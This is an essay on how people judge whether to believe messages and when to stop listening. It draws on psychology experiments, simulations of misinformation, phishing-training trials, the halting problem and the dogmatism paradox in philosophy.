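In a 2004 study by Fabrice Clément and colleagues, children met one puppet that always gave the right answer and another that gave strange answers. Four- and five-year-olds tended to believe the reliable puppet, but they trusted their own eyes when it contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less consistent. In a 2009 study of honesty by Olivier Mascaro and Sperber, three-year-olds preferred a "kind" puppet's claims to a "mean" one's, but tended to believe a puppet even after hearing that it always told lies. Children aged four and over worked out that the opposite of what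 it said was true.

Three-year-olds seem especially slow to stop trusting what people tell them. Vikram Jaswal and colleagues reported in 2010 that three-year-olds kept following an adult who repeatedly told them the wrong hiding place for a sticker. When an arrow repeatedly pointed to the wrong place instead, they soon learned to ignore it.

Michaelian objects that the children in the puppet studies were either told in advance which puppet to distrust or saw that puppet make mistakes. The experiments show that children can use evidence about a speaker, but not that they can tell a stranger is dishonest without it. Adults may not be much better at this. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov found in 2006 that people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation measures how closely the judgments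 agreed, not whether they were accurate. People tend to trust baby-faced strangers more, with no apparent reason to do so.

People notice obvious motives. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts but was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

It is hard to judge how far a motive has distorted what someone says. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and they exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers discounted the advice too little, and their guesses were worse than those of people who knew nothing about the conflict of interest. A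 dealer who admits to being on commission may therefore benefit more from the disclosure than the customer does.

### When a message is worth believing

How sure should a listener be before she believes something? Suppose that believing a true message gains her *b*, believing a false one costs her *c*, and ignoring the message leaves her as she was. If the message is true with probability *p*, believing it brings her, on average:

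*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is greater than zero when:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the customer would gain 1 from a good car and lose 4 from a bad one, she should believe the dealer only if the chance that he is telling the truth is above 4/5.

Suppose 70% of his claims are true. If the customer rejects ten of them, she gives up seven gains of 1 and avoids three losses of 4, so she comes out 5 ahead despite being wrong about seven of the ten. Rejecting many true messages can therefore be sensible, which is one reason to expect vigilance to err towards rejection.

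With other values of *b* and *c*, the rule favours belief. If someone shouts that the building is on fire, leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying could be fatal. With *b* = 9 and *c* = 1, the listener should leave even if the chance of a fire is only slightly above 10%. Manipulators can exploit this by making disbelief seem risky. The dealer does this by inventing a buyer who is due at noon, which makes the customer think she could lose the car if she ignores the claim.

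The rule also shows how little it helps to feel that someone is lying. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, people took 47% of lies for lies, but also 39% of truths. If nine statements in ten are true, the probability that a statement is true even though it strikes the listener as a lie is:

(0.9 × 0.39) / (0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.88

For a statement that strikes her as true, the probability is about 0.91. Both probabilities are above 0.8, so her feeling should not change what she does. This supports Michaelian on watching faces, but a contradiction in the car's papers could lower the probability far more than her feeling does.

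Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used a simulation to ask whether false belief or excessive doubt does more damage to what the public knows. A thousand simulated people encountered news, 5% of which was misinformation. On average, they accepted 60% of the reliable news and 30% of the misinformation, rates that the appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, bases on experiments. The score for each 100 items was the number of reliable ones accepted minus the number of false ones accepted:

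0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 57 − 1.5 = 55.5

Ending all belief in misinformation would therefore add only 1.5 points. Acerbi and colleagues report that people would gain as much by accepting one percentage point more of the reliable news. Their starting figures suggest about 1.6, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The result assumes that a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good. If a false belief did four times as much harm, ending belief in misinformation would be worth 6 points, and acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by more than six percentage points to match that. Acerbi and colleagues reply that reliable information could counter every falsehood, so for every very harmful falsehood there is an equally valuable truth. However, that truth is valuable only to people who receive it in time.

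The 5% figure also comes from studies of the United States and Europe that classified news by its source and left out group chats and memes. Reliable sources can mislead people too. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts on Facebook reduced Americans' intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. Many of the unflagged posts came from mainstream news outlets.

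### Is gullibility overrated?

In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) concludes from experiments like these that people are good at judging plausibility, sources and arguments. The podcast 80,000 Hours summarises his position as being that people are "much too hard rather than too easy to influence". He points to the poor record of mass persuasion, and the measured effects of campaigns are indeed mostly small.

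Millions of people profess absurd beliefs, but Mercier argues that many of these are "reflective" beliefs, which people hold without letting them guide much of what they do. "Intuitive" beliefs do guide behaviour. If his wife tells him she will be at home tonight, for example, he plans his evening around it. During the 2016 American election, a rumour spread that senior Democrats were running a child sex ring from a pizzeria in Washington. Upworthy Science recounts that millions passed the story on, but one man went there with a rifle to free the children. If all of them had believed it as firmly as they believe a spouse, others would probably have gone too. Mercier thinks people often profess strange beliefs for social reasons, such as the companionship and sense of discovery that flat-earth groups offer.

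Refusing a vaccine is an action, so Mercier explains it differently. Some people have opposed vaccination almost everywhere since it began. In Britain, opponents once feared that it would turn people into cows, and more recently that it causes autism. Since the opposition stays much the same while the stories change, he argues that people mostly use the stories to justify an unease they already have about injecting a healthy child with something related to a disease. On this account, the false claims succeed because they fit an intuition and so pass the check against prior belief.

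In his *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) for Traditions of Conflict, the anthropology writer William Buckner agrees that people aren't especially gullible but thinks Mercier underestimates deception. If people reject messages that don't fit their views, they are more open to those that do, so a deceiver can choose lies that fit.

Buckner also uses Mercier's own story against him. A stranger who claimed to be a doctor once talked Mercier into lending him twenty euros for a taxi. The man had given a false name, and Mercier lost the money. Mercier explains that it is awkward to accuse a respectable-looking person of fraud. Buckner thinks this awkwardness is why such deception is common. Whichever of them is right about gullibility, the trick worked partly through social pressure.

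Checking may encourage better deception. Buckner cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans' performances become more elaborate because they compete to convince observers that they can influence illness or the weather. Buckner also describes blacksmith clans among the Mande people of West Africa, who cultivate a belief in their mysterious powers. Clan members generally share this belief, so a listener looking for signs of dishonesty would find none.

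The philosopher Neil Levy argues that it is rational to rely on those who appear to know, since nobody can personally verify the evidence on vaccines or the climate. In his view, false beliefs spread when people do this in a polluted information environment, where sham experts and journals imitate the signs of reliability. He doubts that teaching people to reason better will help much, and thinks it makes more sense to clean up that environment.

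When the interviewer raised a similar worry about large amounts of plausible junk, Mercier replied that people mostly rely on sources they already trust, such as a good newspaper or a knowledgeable colleague, and that junk elsewhere needn't change this. This is a good answer for people who have such sources, but it doesn't help someone who trusts a sham expert because he looked like a real one.

Some false beliefs have also led people to do themselves great harm. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting after a young woman, Nongqawuse, prophesied that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Around 40,000 people are thought to have starved. War with the British and a cattle disease had already brought the Xhosa close to ruin, which may have made the prophecy easier to believe. A substantial minority refused to obey it. Ordinary vigilance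 did not prevent the disaster, though the episode doesn't show that people believe whatever they hear.

### Can people learn to check better?

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease after a vaccine. He tested this on beliefs that Americans had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. A strong attack easily weakened these beliefs. People resisted it better if they had first read mild objections and the answers to them. Reading only arguments in favour of the belief helped much less.

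Sander van der Linden has helped revive this approach, called inoculation. Modern versions usually teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of defending a single belief. In the game *Bad News*, players build a following by spreading fake news. Jon Roozenbeek and van der Linden reported in 2019 that players rated manipulative posts as less reliable after playing, though the study had no comparison group. In 2022 they and their colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as false dilemmas and emotional language. In a trial on YouTube, people who had seen a video identified the technique about five percentage points more often than those who had not.

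Readers can give false posts lower ratings without getting better at telling them from true ones. Suppose a reader accepts 60% of true posts and 30% of false ones. If training brings these figures to 60% and 20%, she has become better at telling them apart. If it brings them to 50% and 20%, she has only become more suspicious, because the gap is still 30 points.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, using a method that distinguishes between getting better at telling true stories from false ones and becoming more inclined to call any story false. They found that the games mainly had the second effect. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues reported that fact-checks, media literacy training and other common measures made people more sceptical of true information as well as false.

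Almog Simchon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025. Across 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants in total, they found that the training helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Their analysis covers more evidence, but van der Linden was one of the researchers, so an independent analysis would be useful. The design of the training also seems to matter. Johannes Leder and colleagues found in 2024 that players learned to tell true from false better when the game included exercises with feedback. The benefits of inoculation tend to fade over weeks without a reminder.

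Even training that only raises suspicion may be worthwhile for some people, depending on how much of what they read is false. Such training might lower the share of true stories a reader believes from 60% to 50%, and the share of false stories from 30% to 20%. If 5% of her news is false, she loses 19 true stories for every false one she avoids, so the training is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. If half the messages in her inbox are frauds, the same change loses her only one genuine message for each fraud she avoids, and a fraud can do her far more harm than a missed offer.

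## How people stop taking in a message

A customer who checks a dealer's claims carefully will still accept a false one now and then, and the longer she stays, the more claims she hears. Suppose each false claim has an independent 2% chance of getting past her checks. The chance that at least one of *n* such claims gets through is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For ten claims this is 18%, and for fifty it is 64%. She can reduce it by checking better. She can also reduce it by leaving, even if she doesn't know which claims are false. Computer scientists also want programs to stop, because they have proved that no checker can always tell a safe program from a dangerous one.

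### Why no program can check every program

Some programs finish and others run forever, for example because an instruction tells the computer to repeat that same instruction. Programmers would like a checker that reads any program and its input and correctly predicts whether the program will finish. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers contains the essentials of a proof that no such checker can exist.

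Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* why the obvious ways to check whether a program will finish don't work. A checker could run the program for a million steps, but some programs finish on step 1,000,001. It could also watch for the computer to return to exactly the same state as before, because the program would then repeat itself forever. But a program with unlimited memory can keep writing new symbols forever without repeating a state.

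The proof rules out every other method too. Suppose someone has a perfect checker. She could use it to write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program as input. Contrary uses the checker to determine whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the checker outputs yes and stops immediately if it outputs no.

She then gives Contrary its own text. If the checker predicts that Contrary will finish, Contrary runs forever, and if it predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary finishes. The checker is wrong either way, so it isn't perfect.

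In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) applied the same reasoning to viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. An attacker can write a program that runs a supposedly perfect detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector is wrong either way.

Cohen pointed out that anyone can still write a detector for a particular virus, for instance one that looks for a line of code the virus leaves at the start of infected files. But an attacker who knows this can change the line. A detector that always gives an answer must therefore miss some viruses or reject some harmless programs. Rejecting every program would catch every virus but make the computer unusable.

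The practical remedy is to set a limit. The computer stops any program that has not finished after a certain time or number of steps, so no one has to work out whether it would ever have finished. The drawback is that some of these programs needed only a little longer. Similarly, a customer who leaves every dealership after an hour may miss a good car, but no dealer can keep talking until she gives in.

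Evans also mentions a remedy that lets a suspicious program run but redirects its changes to a copy of the files, which the computer later deletes. A customer does something similar if she hears the dealer out after leaving her bank card at home.

### A record for every record player

In *Contracrostipunctus*, a comic dialogue in Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a Crab buys a record player that can supposedly reproduce any sound. His friend the Tortoise studies the design, works out which sounds would shake the machine to pieces, and brings him a record of them called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". The Crab buys a better machine, and the Tortoise makes another record. A cruder machine would survive, but only because it couldn't reproduce every sound.

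Eventually the Crab orders Record Player Omega, which scans every record before playing it and rebuilds itself if the sounds would break it. The Tortoise hints that even this machine did not defeat him. The scanner and the rebuilding equipment are also part of the machine, so an attacker can target them too.

Hofstadter wrote the story to illustrate Gödel's theorem, but it also fits Turing's and Cohen's results. These results do not imply that every mind has a fatal message of its own, like the pictures in Langford's story.

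The theorems concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could run any program on it until the program finished or repeated a state. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to a laptop. Running this test is hopeless in practice, though, because even with 16 kilobytes of memory, the number of possible states is more than 39,000 digits long. The theorems also don't show that a checker's mistakes are common or harmful. A program that never finishes may do no damage, and its user can switch it off.

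The Tortoise also had the manufacturer's plans, which nobody has for a brain, and the Crab was happy to play whatever the Tortoise brought him. People are more like the cruder machine, because they fail to take in much of what reaches them. They can also refuse to listen or stop partway through. Whether any message could do lasting harm to anyone who heard it is a question about brains that mathematics can't answer.

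### Boredom and effort

People rarely set themselves a time limit for listening, but thinking becomes unpleasant after a while. In experiments that Wouter Kool and colleagues published in 2010, people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards that set them simple tasks. One deck made them switch between tasks more often, and people tended to settle on the other, easier deck, including some who hadn't noticed any difference.

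Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects what else a person could be doing with the same mental capacity. On this account, a dull sales talk should feel harder to follow when the customer has a phone in her hand. The idea is plausible but hard to test because researchers can't easily measure how much a person values the alternatives.

Boredom can be a strong motive. In a 2014 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people sat alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave them an electric shock. Among those who had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button.

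Boredom also limits how much a persuader can gain from repetition. Repeating a short claim makes it seem truer, but repeating a whole argument too often can make it less persuasive. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same arguments one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but lower again after five, when students also thought of more objections.

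Boredom is a flawed defence because it depends on how interesting a message is rather than whether it is true. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this. A company that wants people to stop reading can therefore write a long, dull document.

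### The feeling that something is wrong

People may also stop because what they hear doesn't quite fit. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Wim De Neys and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who gave the wrong answer were less confident than they were on a similar problem where the intuitive answer was correct. They seemed to sense a difficulty, but not strongly enough to work out the right answer. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the pause that should follow such a doubt an "interruption reflex".

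People sometimes don't doubt a false message even when they know the facts. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people in 1981 how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Moses is similar enough to Noah that the question sounds right. Similarly, a car dealer who leaves a single repair off a long list probably avoids the suspicion that claiming the car has never needed a repair would invite.

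Cohen noted a similar problem with software that raises an alarm when suspicious events become too frequent. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Slow frauds seem to work this way, because no step is much stranger than the one before. Schneier on Security describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s claiming to be a police officer. Over long calls, he talked managers into strip-searching their employees. Probably few of them would have agreed to this in the first minute.

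### Seeing through a sales pitch

People who realise that someone is trying to persuade them have a reason to stop taking in the message, even if they can find nothing wrong with it. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani studied this in 2000 with stories about a shop assistant who flatters a customer. Participants who played the customer and had the purchase to think about were less suspicious than those who only observed, unless the assistant's motive was obvious. A friend who comes along on a shopping trip may therefore be more suspicious of a salesperson than the buyer is.

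A warning can help people resist persuasion if it comes early enough. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told high-school students that they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. Students warned ten minutes ahead were harder to persuade than those warned just before the talk, probably because they had time to think of objections. People also have to notice the warning. In 2016 Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans found that fewer than one in ten readers recognised a news-style advertisement as advertising, despite its label.

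Pressure can provoke resistance. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm gave the name "reactance" to the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested it ten years later by putting signs in university toilets. A sign that forbade writing on the walls "under any circumstances" attracted more graffiti than one that politely asked people not to.

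Reactance doesn't depend on whether advice is good, so it can make people reject a doctor's advice as readily as a bully's. It is also easy to reduce. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual asked strangers in the street for money for the bus, and 10% agreed. When they added that the person was free to accept or refuse, nearly 48% agreed. Christopher Carpenter reviewed experiments with this phrase in 2013 and found that it generally works, but less well when people don't have to act at once. The phrase is therefore less likely to win over a customer who goes home before deciding.

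### Refusing to look

People can also avoid a message entirely. In 2017 Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl offered Americans a chance to win $10 for reading statements from the other side of the same-sex marriage debate, or $7 for reading statements from their own side. About two-thirds chose their own side, and supporters and opponents did so at similar rates.

Ignoring a message is a stronger defence than checking it, since an argument can't persuade someone who never reads it. But ignoring messages blocks corrections along with lies, and a manipulator can encourage it. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members don't hear the other side, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned not to trust it. The leader of an echo chamber doesn't have to keep outside arguments away from his followers, because they will dismiss those arguments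 anyway.

### Leaving no time to stop

Urgency, by contrast, keeps people from stopping when they should. By inventing another buyer, the dealer gives the customer a reason to put off her doubts until after she has paid.

In 2020, Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested how hurry affects belief. People judged news headlines within seven seconds while trying to remember a pattern of dots. They then judged the same headlines with no time limit and nothing to remember. With more time, they believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones, so time to think made them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

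Hurry also gives an advantage to whoever speaks first. In a 1983 study by Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund, people under time pressure relied more on the first things they learned about a job candidate. A car dealer can use this by praising the engine before mentioning the rust.

### A false sense of clarity

A manipulator may also want people to stop thinking once they reach his conclusion. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some sign that they have thought enough about a subject. Nguyen suggests that they often keep going while they feel confused and move on once the subject feels clear. If a manipulator can produce that feeling of clarity without real understanding, people will stop before they find the flaws in his conclusion.

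Nguyen considers what real understanding is like to work out how someone might fake this feeling. Facts that seemed unrelated fit together, and people can easily come up with explanations and pass them on to others. A false system can provide all of these pleasures, and its inventor has an advantage over an honest scientist because he doesn't have to make it fit the evidence. The system also only needs to be convincing on the surface if people stop before they look deeper.

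Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's clearest example. Someone who believes that a secret elite controls the press and the universities can instantly explain almost any disagreement. The flat-earth campaigner Mark Sargent told CNN that his theory made life and the universe feel "more manageable".

Numbers can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The United Nations' Human Development Index reduces a country's quality of life to one score, which is easy to quote and compare. Nguyen worries that this ease stops people from asking what the score leaves out. Students may likewise come to judge their education by their grades.

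Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Two psychological findings support parts of it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked, so they had overestimated their understanding. In 2008 Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn led students to feel that they had learned some word pairs better than others, although they remembered both sets equally well. Students mostly chose to restudy the pairs they felt they had learned less well, which suggests that the feeling itself influenced when they stopped studying.

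However, word pairs are very different from political beliefs. People may accept a conspiracy theory because it makes their group look good or fits what they already think, and the sense of clarity may come afterwards.

Nguyen advises people to be suspicious of ideas that feel too satisfying, much as they have learned to distrust food that tastes a little too good. But good explanations are satisfying too. An engineer can learn which ideas are wrong when a bridge falls down, but a theory about other people's hidden motives rarely fails so visibly. Without such feedback, people who follow the advice could reject sound explanations along with false ones.

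### Slogans and the wish for an answer

In 1961, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described a cruder way of ending thought. He had interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform", and noticed that it compressed difficult questions into "brief, highly reductive, definitive-sounding phrases", which he called thought-terminating clichés. Calling an objection "bourgeois", for instance, dismissed it without answering it.

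Lifton's interviews can't show how much effect the phrases themselves had, because the prisoners he interviewed had also faced threats, exhaustion and constant group pressure. An experiment by Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh in 2000 isolated a much milder effect, in which rhyme made a claim more convincing. People rated "woes unite foes" as a more accurate description of human behaviour than "woes unite enemies", though the two mean the same. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's claim from its wording.

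Some people are more eager than others to reach a conclusion. Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published a questionnaire in 1994 that measures this "need for closure", which includes a liking for order and a dislike of ambiguity. In a 1996 review, they described how people with a strong need for closure "seize" on early information and then "freeze" on the opinion they have formed.

In experiments that Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem published in 1993, people discussed a legal case with a partner. Those with a high need for closure were harder to persuade if they had enough information to form an opinion beforehand, but easier if they did not. A noisy printer in the room, which made people keener to finish, produced a similar pattern. A dealer may therefore have a better chance of persuading such a customer by reaching them before his competitors do.

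### Can people learn to pause?

Employers spend a lot of money trying to teach people to think before they click on a link. Many send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. Anyone who clicks sees a page of advice.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups each saw a different kind of training if they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message.

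On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw the error message. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on emails about a problem with their account or password, but 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. The researchers did not set out to compare urgent emails with routine ones, but people evidently click on emails that don't alarm them.

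By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, compared with about 10% in the first month. Employees clicked on about 13% of all the emails, and if everyone had been equally likely to click, roughly two-thirds would have done so at least once. Some people were therefore more susceptible than others, but clicking was not limited to a small group.

The hospital's staff also had to complete a longer security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how likely they were to click.

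The fake emails taught so little partly because most people didn't click in a given month, so they never saw the training. Those who did see it paid little attention. Depending on the type of training, 37% to 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, though software that blocks the timer may account for some of these. People completed only 24% of sessions.

People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who saw one but didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, since people who finished a page of plain advice showed no such benefit. However, the exercise took more effort to finish than the page, so the people who finished it may also have been more careful.

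Other large trials have also had discouraging results. According to Ho and colleagues, Daniele Lain's team followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that those who received phishing training clicked more often than those who did not. An earlier randomised trial by Deanna Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. Laboratory studies have produced much better results, but their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the training, in one case about 15 minutes. People can evidently learn to recognise phishing when they concentrate, but at work the training interrupts them while they are trying to do something else.

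Reminders may be more useful than lessons. In a later study, Lain's team found that training worked no better than emails warning people of consequences if they clicked again. Their larger trial also found that people were less likely to fall for suspicious emails with a warning displayed at the top. Lisa Fazio reported in 2020 that people were less willing to share false headlines if they first had to explain why the headline was true or false, at least when they had not seen it before. These prompts come at the moment of decision, so people don't have to remember to pause.

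## Whether it is reasonable to refuse an argument one cannot answer

Suppose a mechanic tells a woman that the car she is thinking of buying has a dangerously rusty frame. The dealer then explains, with diagrams, why rust in that spot can't weaken the frame. She finds nothing wrong with his explanation but still refuses to buy the car. Several philosophers believe that such a refusal can be reasonable, even though it can look like a failure to think. If people should instead accept any argument they can't answer, then anyone who argues well enough can convince them of anything.

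### Evidence against what one knows

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a lecture in Cambridge containing an argument that seems to justify ignoring every objection to what one knows. Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. If a woman knows that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, because it supports something false. She can work this out before she sees any such evidence. Nobody should change their mind because of evidence they know to be misleading, so she may apparently ignore all of it. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox because each step looks sound but hardly anyone accepts the conclusion.

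The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example from Roy Sorensen. A man knows his car is in the car park. Doug, a reliable colleague, tells him a truck has just towed away a car exactly like it. By Kripke's argument, the man can dismiss Doug's report as misleading, then a phone call from the towing company, and even the fact that he can't see his car when he goes to look.

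Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Until Doug speaks, the man knows where his car is, and so knows that any report to the contrary would be misleading. Doug's report gives him a good reason for doubt, so he no longer knows where his car is, and therefore no longer knows that the report is misleading. This is true even if the car is still there and Doug saw a different one.

Sorensen explained in 1988 why the man can't use his original knowledge that "if Doug says my car has gone, Doug's report is misleading" to dismiss the report. Someone who knows "if A, then B" can normally conclude B on learning A, but here learning A removes the man's reason for believing the conditional. Sorensen called this "junk knowledge". Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, give the example of someone who promises to dance in the street with underwear on his head if Mary comes to the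 party. He means that Mary won't come, and if she does, nobody should expect the dance.

Sharon and Spectre think that these solutions leave a deeper problem unsolved. Before Doug speaks, the man still counts as knowing that any evidence against his belief about where the car is would be misleading. It seems implausible that he could learn this just by parking his car. They suspect the fault lies in the principle that people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know. Giving up that principle would be a significant loss, though, because deduction is one of the main ways people extend their knowledge.

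Kripke had a different reply to Harman. As *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) points out, Kripke was talking about a resolution made in advance. If the man avoids Doug, he never hears the report and never loses his knowledge. Kripke even thought this strategy was sometimes rational. I. J. Good, however, proved in 1967 that a person who can get evidence without giving anything up does at least as well, on average, by looking at it before deciding. His proof assumes that she will weigh the evidence correctly. It doesn't cover a sales talk that takes an afternoon and that the customer may weigh badly.

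### Being argued into anything

The blogger Scott Alexander described that danger from experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again that Velikovsky was right.

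Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or waves from a meteor strike, and each seemed to have proved his case. The four theories were incompatible, so at least three were false, and Alexander's sense of being convinced had misled him at least three times out of four. He decided to accept what professional archaeologists believe and not to change his mind about ancient history however good an argument sounded. He called this policy "epistemic learned helplessness", after "learned helplessness", psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure.

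Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He thinks less educated people should apply it much more widely, because a politician or a swindler could otherwise argue them into anything. His only evidence for this is his confidence that he could out-argue most of them. The success of the students who solved the four-card puzzle in groups suggests that ordinary people can recognise a good argument, at least when they can check the answer for themselves, which is harder with a theory about the Flood.

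### What being convinced is worth

If false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones, Alexander writes, then being convinced is no evidence at all. The two are rarely exactly equal, so it is worth calculating what happens when they are close. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. A skilled arguer can make her feel convinced 80% of the time when he is right and 70% of the time when he is wrong. If she feels convinced, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the claim a probability of:

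(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.08 / 0.71 ≈ 0.113

She should therefore move from 10% to about 11.3%, although she may feel almost certain. Only the ratio of the two success rates matters. An arguer who convinced her 80% of the time when right but 8% of the time when wrong would raise the probability to about 53%. The better someone is at defending false claims, the weaker his arguments are as evidence, even when he is right.

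Hearing more arguments from the same person may not help much. Ten arguments with the same success rates would raise a 10% probability to about 30% if her mistakes in judging them were independent. But if a single gap in her knowledge causes all ten mistakes, the later arguments add almost no evidence.

This reasoning no longer justifies refusal when she can check the argument without relying on her impression of it. Suppose the argument depends on a document that would be in a public archive 95% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Finding the document multiplies the odds by 19 and raises her probability that the claim is true from 11.3% to about 71%, provided that the arguer didn't plant it. A short proof in a subject she understands can raise it further, because she is unlikely to find every line correct if the conclusion is false.

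She may also need to act on a claim she doesn't believe, as when someone shouts that the building is on fire. In an extreme case, a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Alexander writes that he has never heard a coherent argument against giving in, but has also never met anyone who lives by the conclusion.

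Nobody knows their own success rates precisely, so a listener has to estimate the 80% and the 70%. One rough method, based on Alexander's cranks, is to read the best cases for several incompatible theories and count how many seem convincing.

### Leaving it to the experts

Someone who won't trust her own reaction to an argument still has to decide what to believe. *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (Huemer, 2005) compares accepting what most experts believe, forming no opinion, and assessing the evidence for oneself. Huemer thinks assessing the evidence, which teachers tend to recommend, is usually the worst choice for an ordinary person who wants to be right about a public controversy.

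Huemer asks readers to imagine two measuring instruments, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the first, even if the second were her own eyes. When experts agree, a layperson who thinks the matter through gains nothing if she reaches their conclusion, and is probably mistaken if she reaches a different one, since the experts know more and have spent longer on it. When experts disagree, as they do about gun control, she is unlikely to succeed where they have failed, so Huemer advises her to suspend judgement.

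Huemer objects to the compromise of consulting the experts and also looking at the arguments, because he thinks people will give their own impressions too much weight, as they often did in the experiments on advice.

Huemer also describes a sincere undergraduate who has taken a course in critical thinking, studied a disputed question in moral philosophy and reached a conclusion. Hardly anyone would adopt that conclusion on his word. Huemer asks why, in that case, the student should trust it himself.

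He allows exceptions for personal decisions that no expert has studied, and for subjects on which the experts are too biased to have made a serious effort. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that critical thinking has a value besides reliability because it helps people form an identity as critical thinkers. That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but forming this identity doesn't make a layperson more likely to be right about gun control.

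A more serious difficulty is that Huemer assumes people can tell who the experts are. Many can't, which is why sham experts exist, and everyone has to use their own judgement to decide whom to trust. But that decision is often easier than judging the argument itself. Even if the customer can't follow the dealer's diagrams, she can see that he will earn a commission and the mechanic won't.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing why

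About 2,400 years ago, Zeno of Elea gave arguments that nothing moves. Most people can't say what is wrong with these arguments, yet they still know that things move. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), extends this point to controversial matters. He thinks a person can know that the Holocaust happened, or that vaccines don't cause autism, while dismissing an argument to the contrary, even if she can't find a flaw in it.

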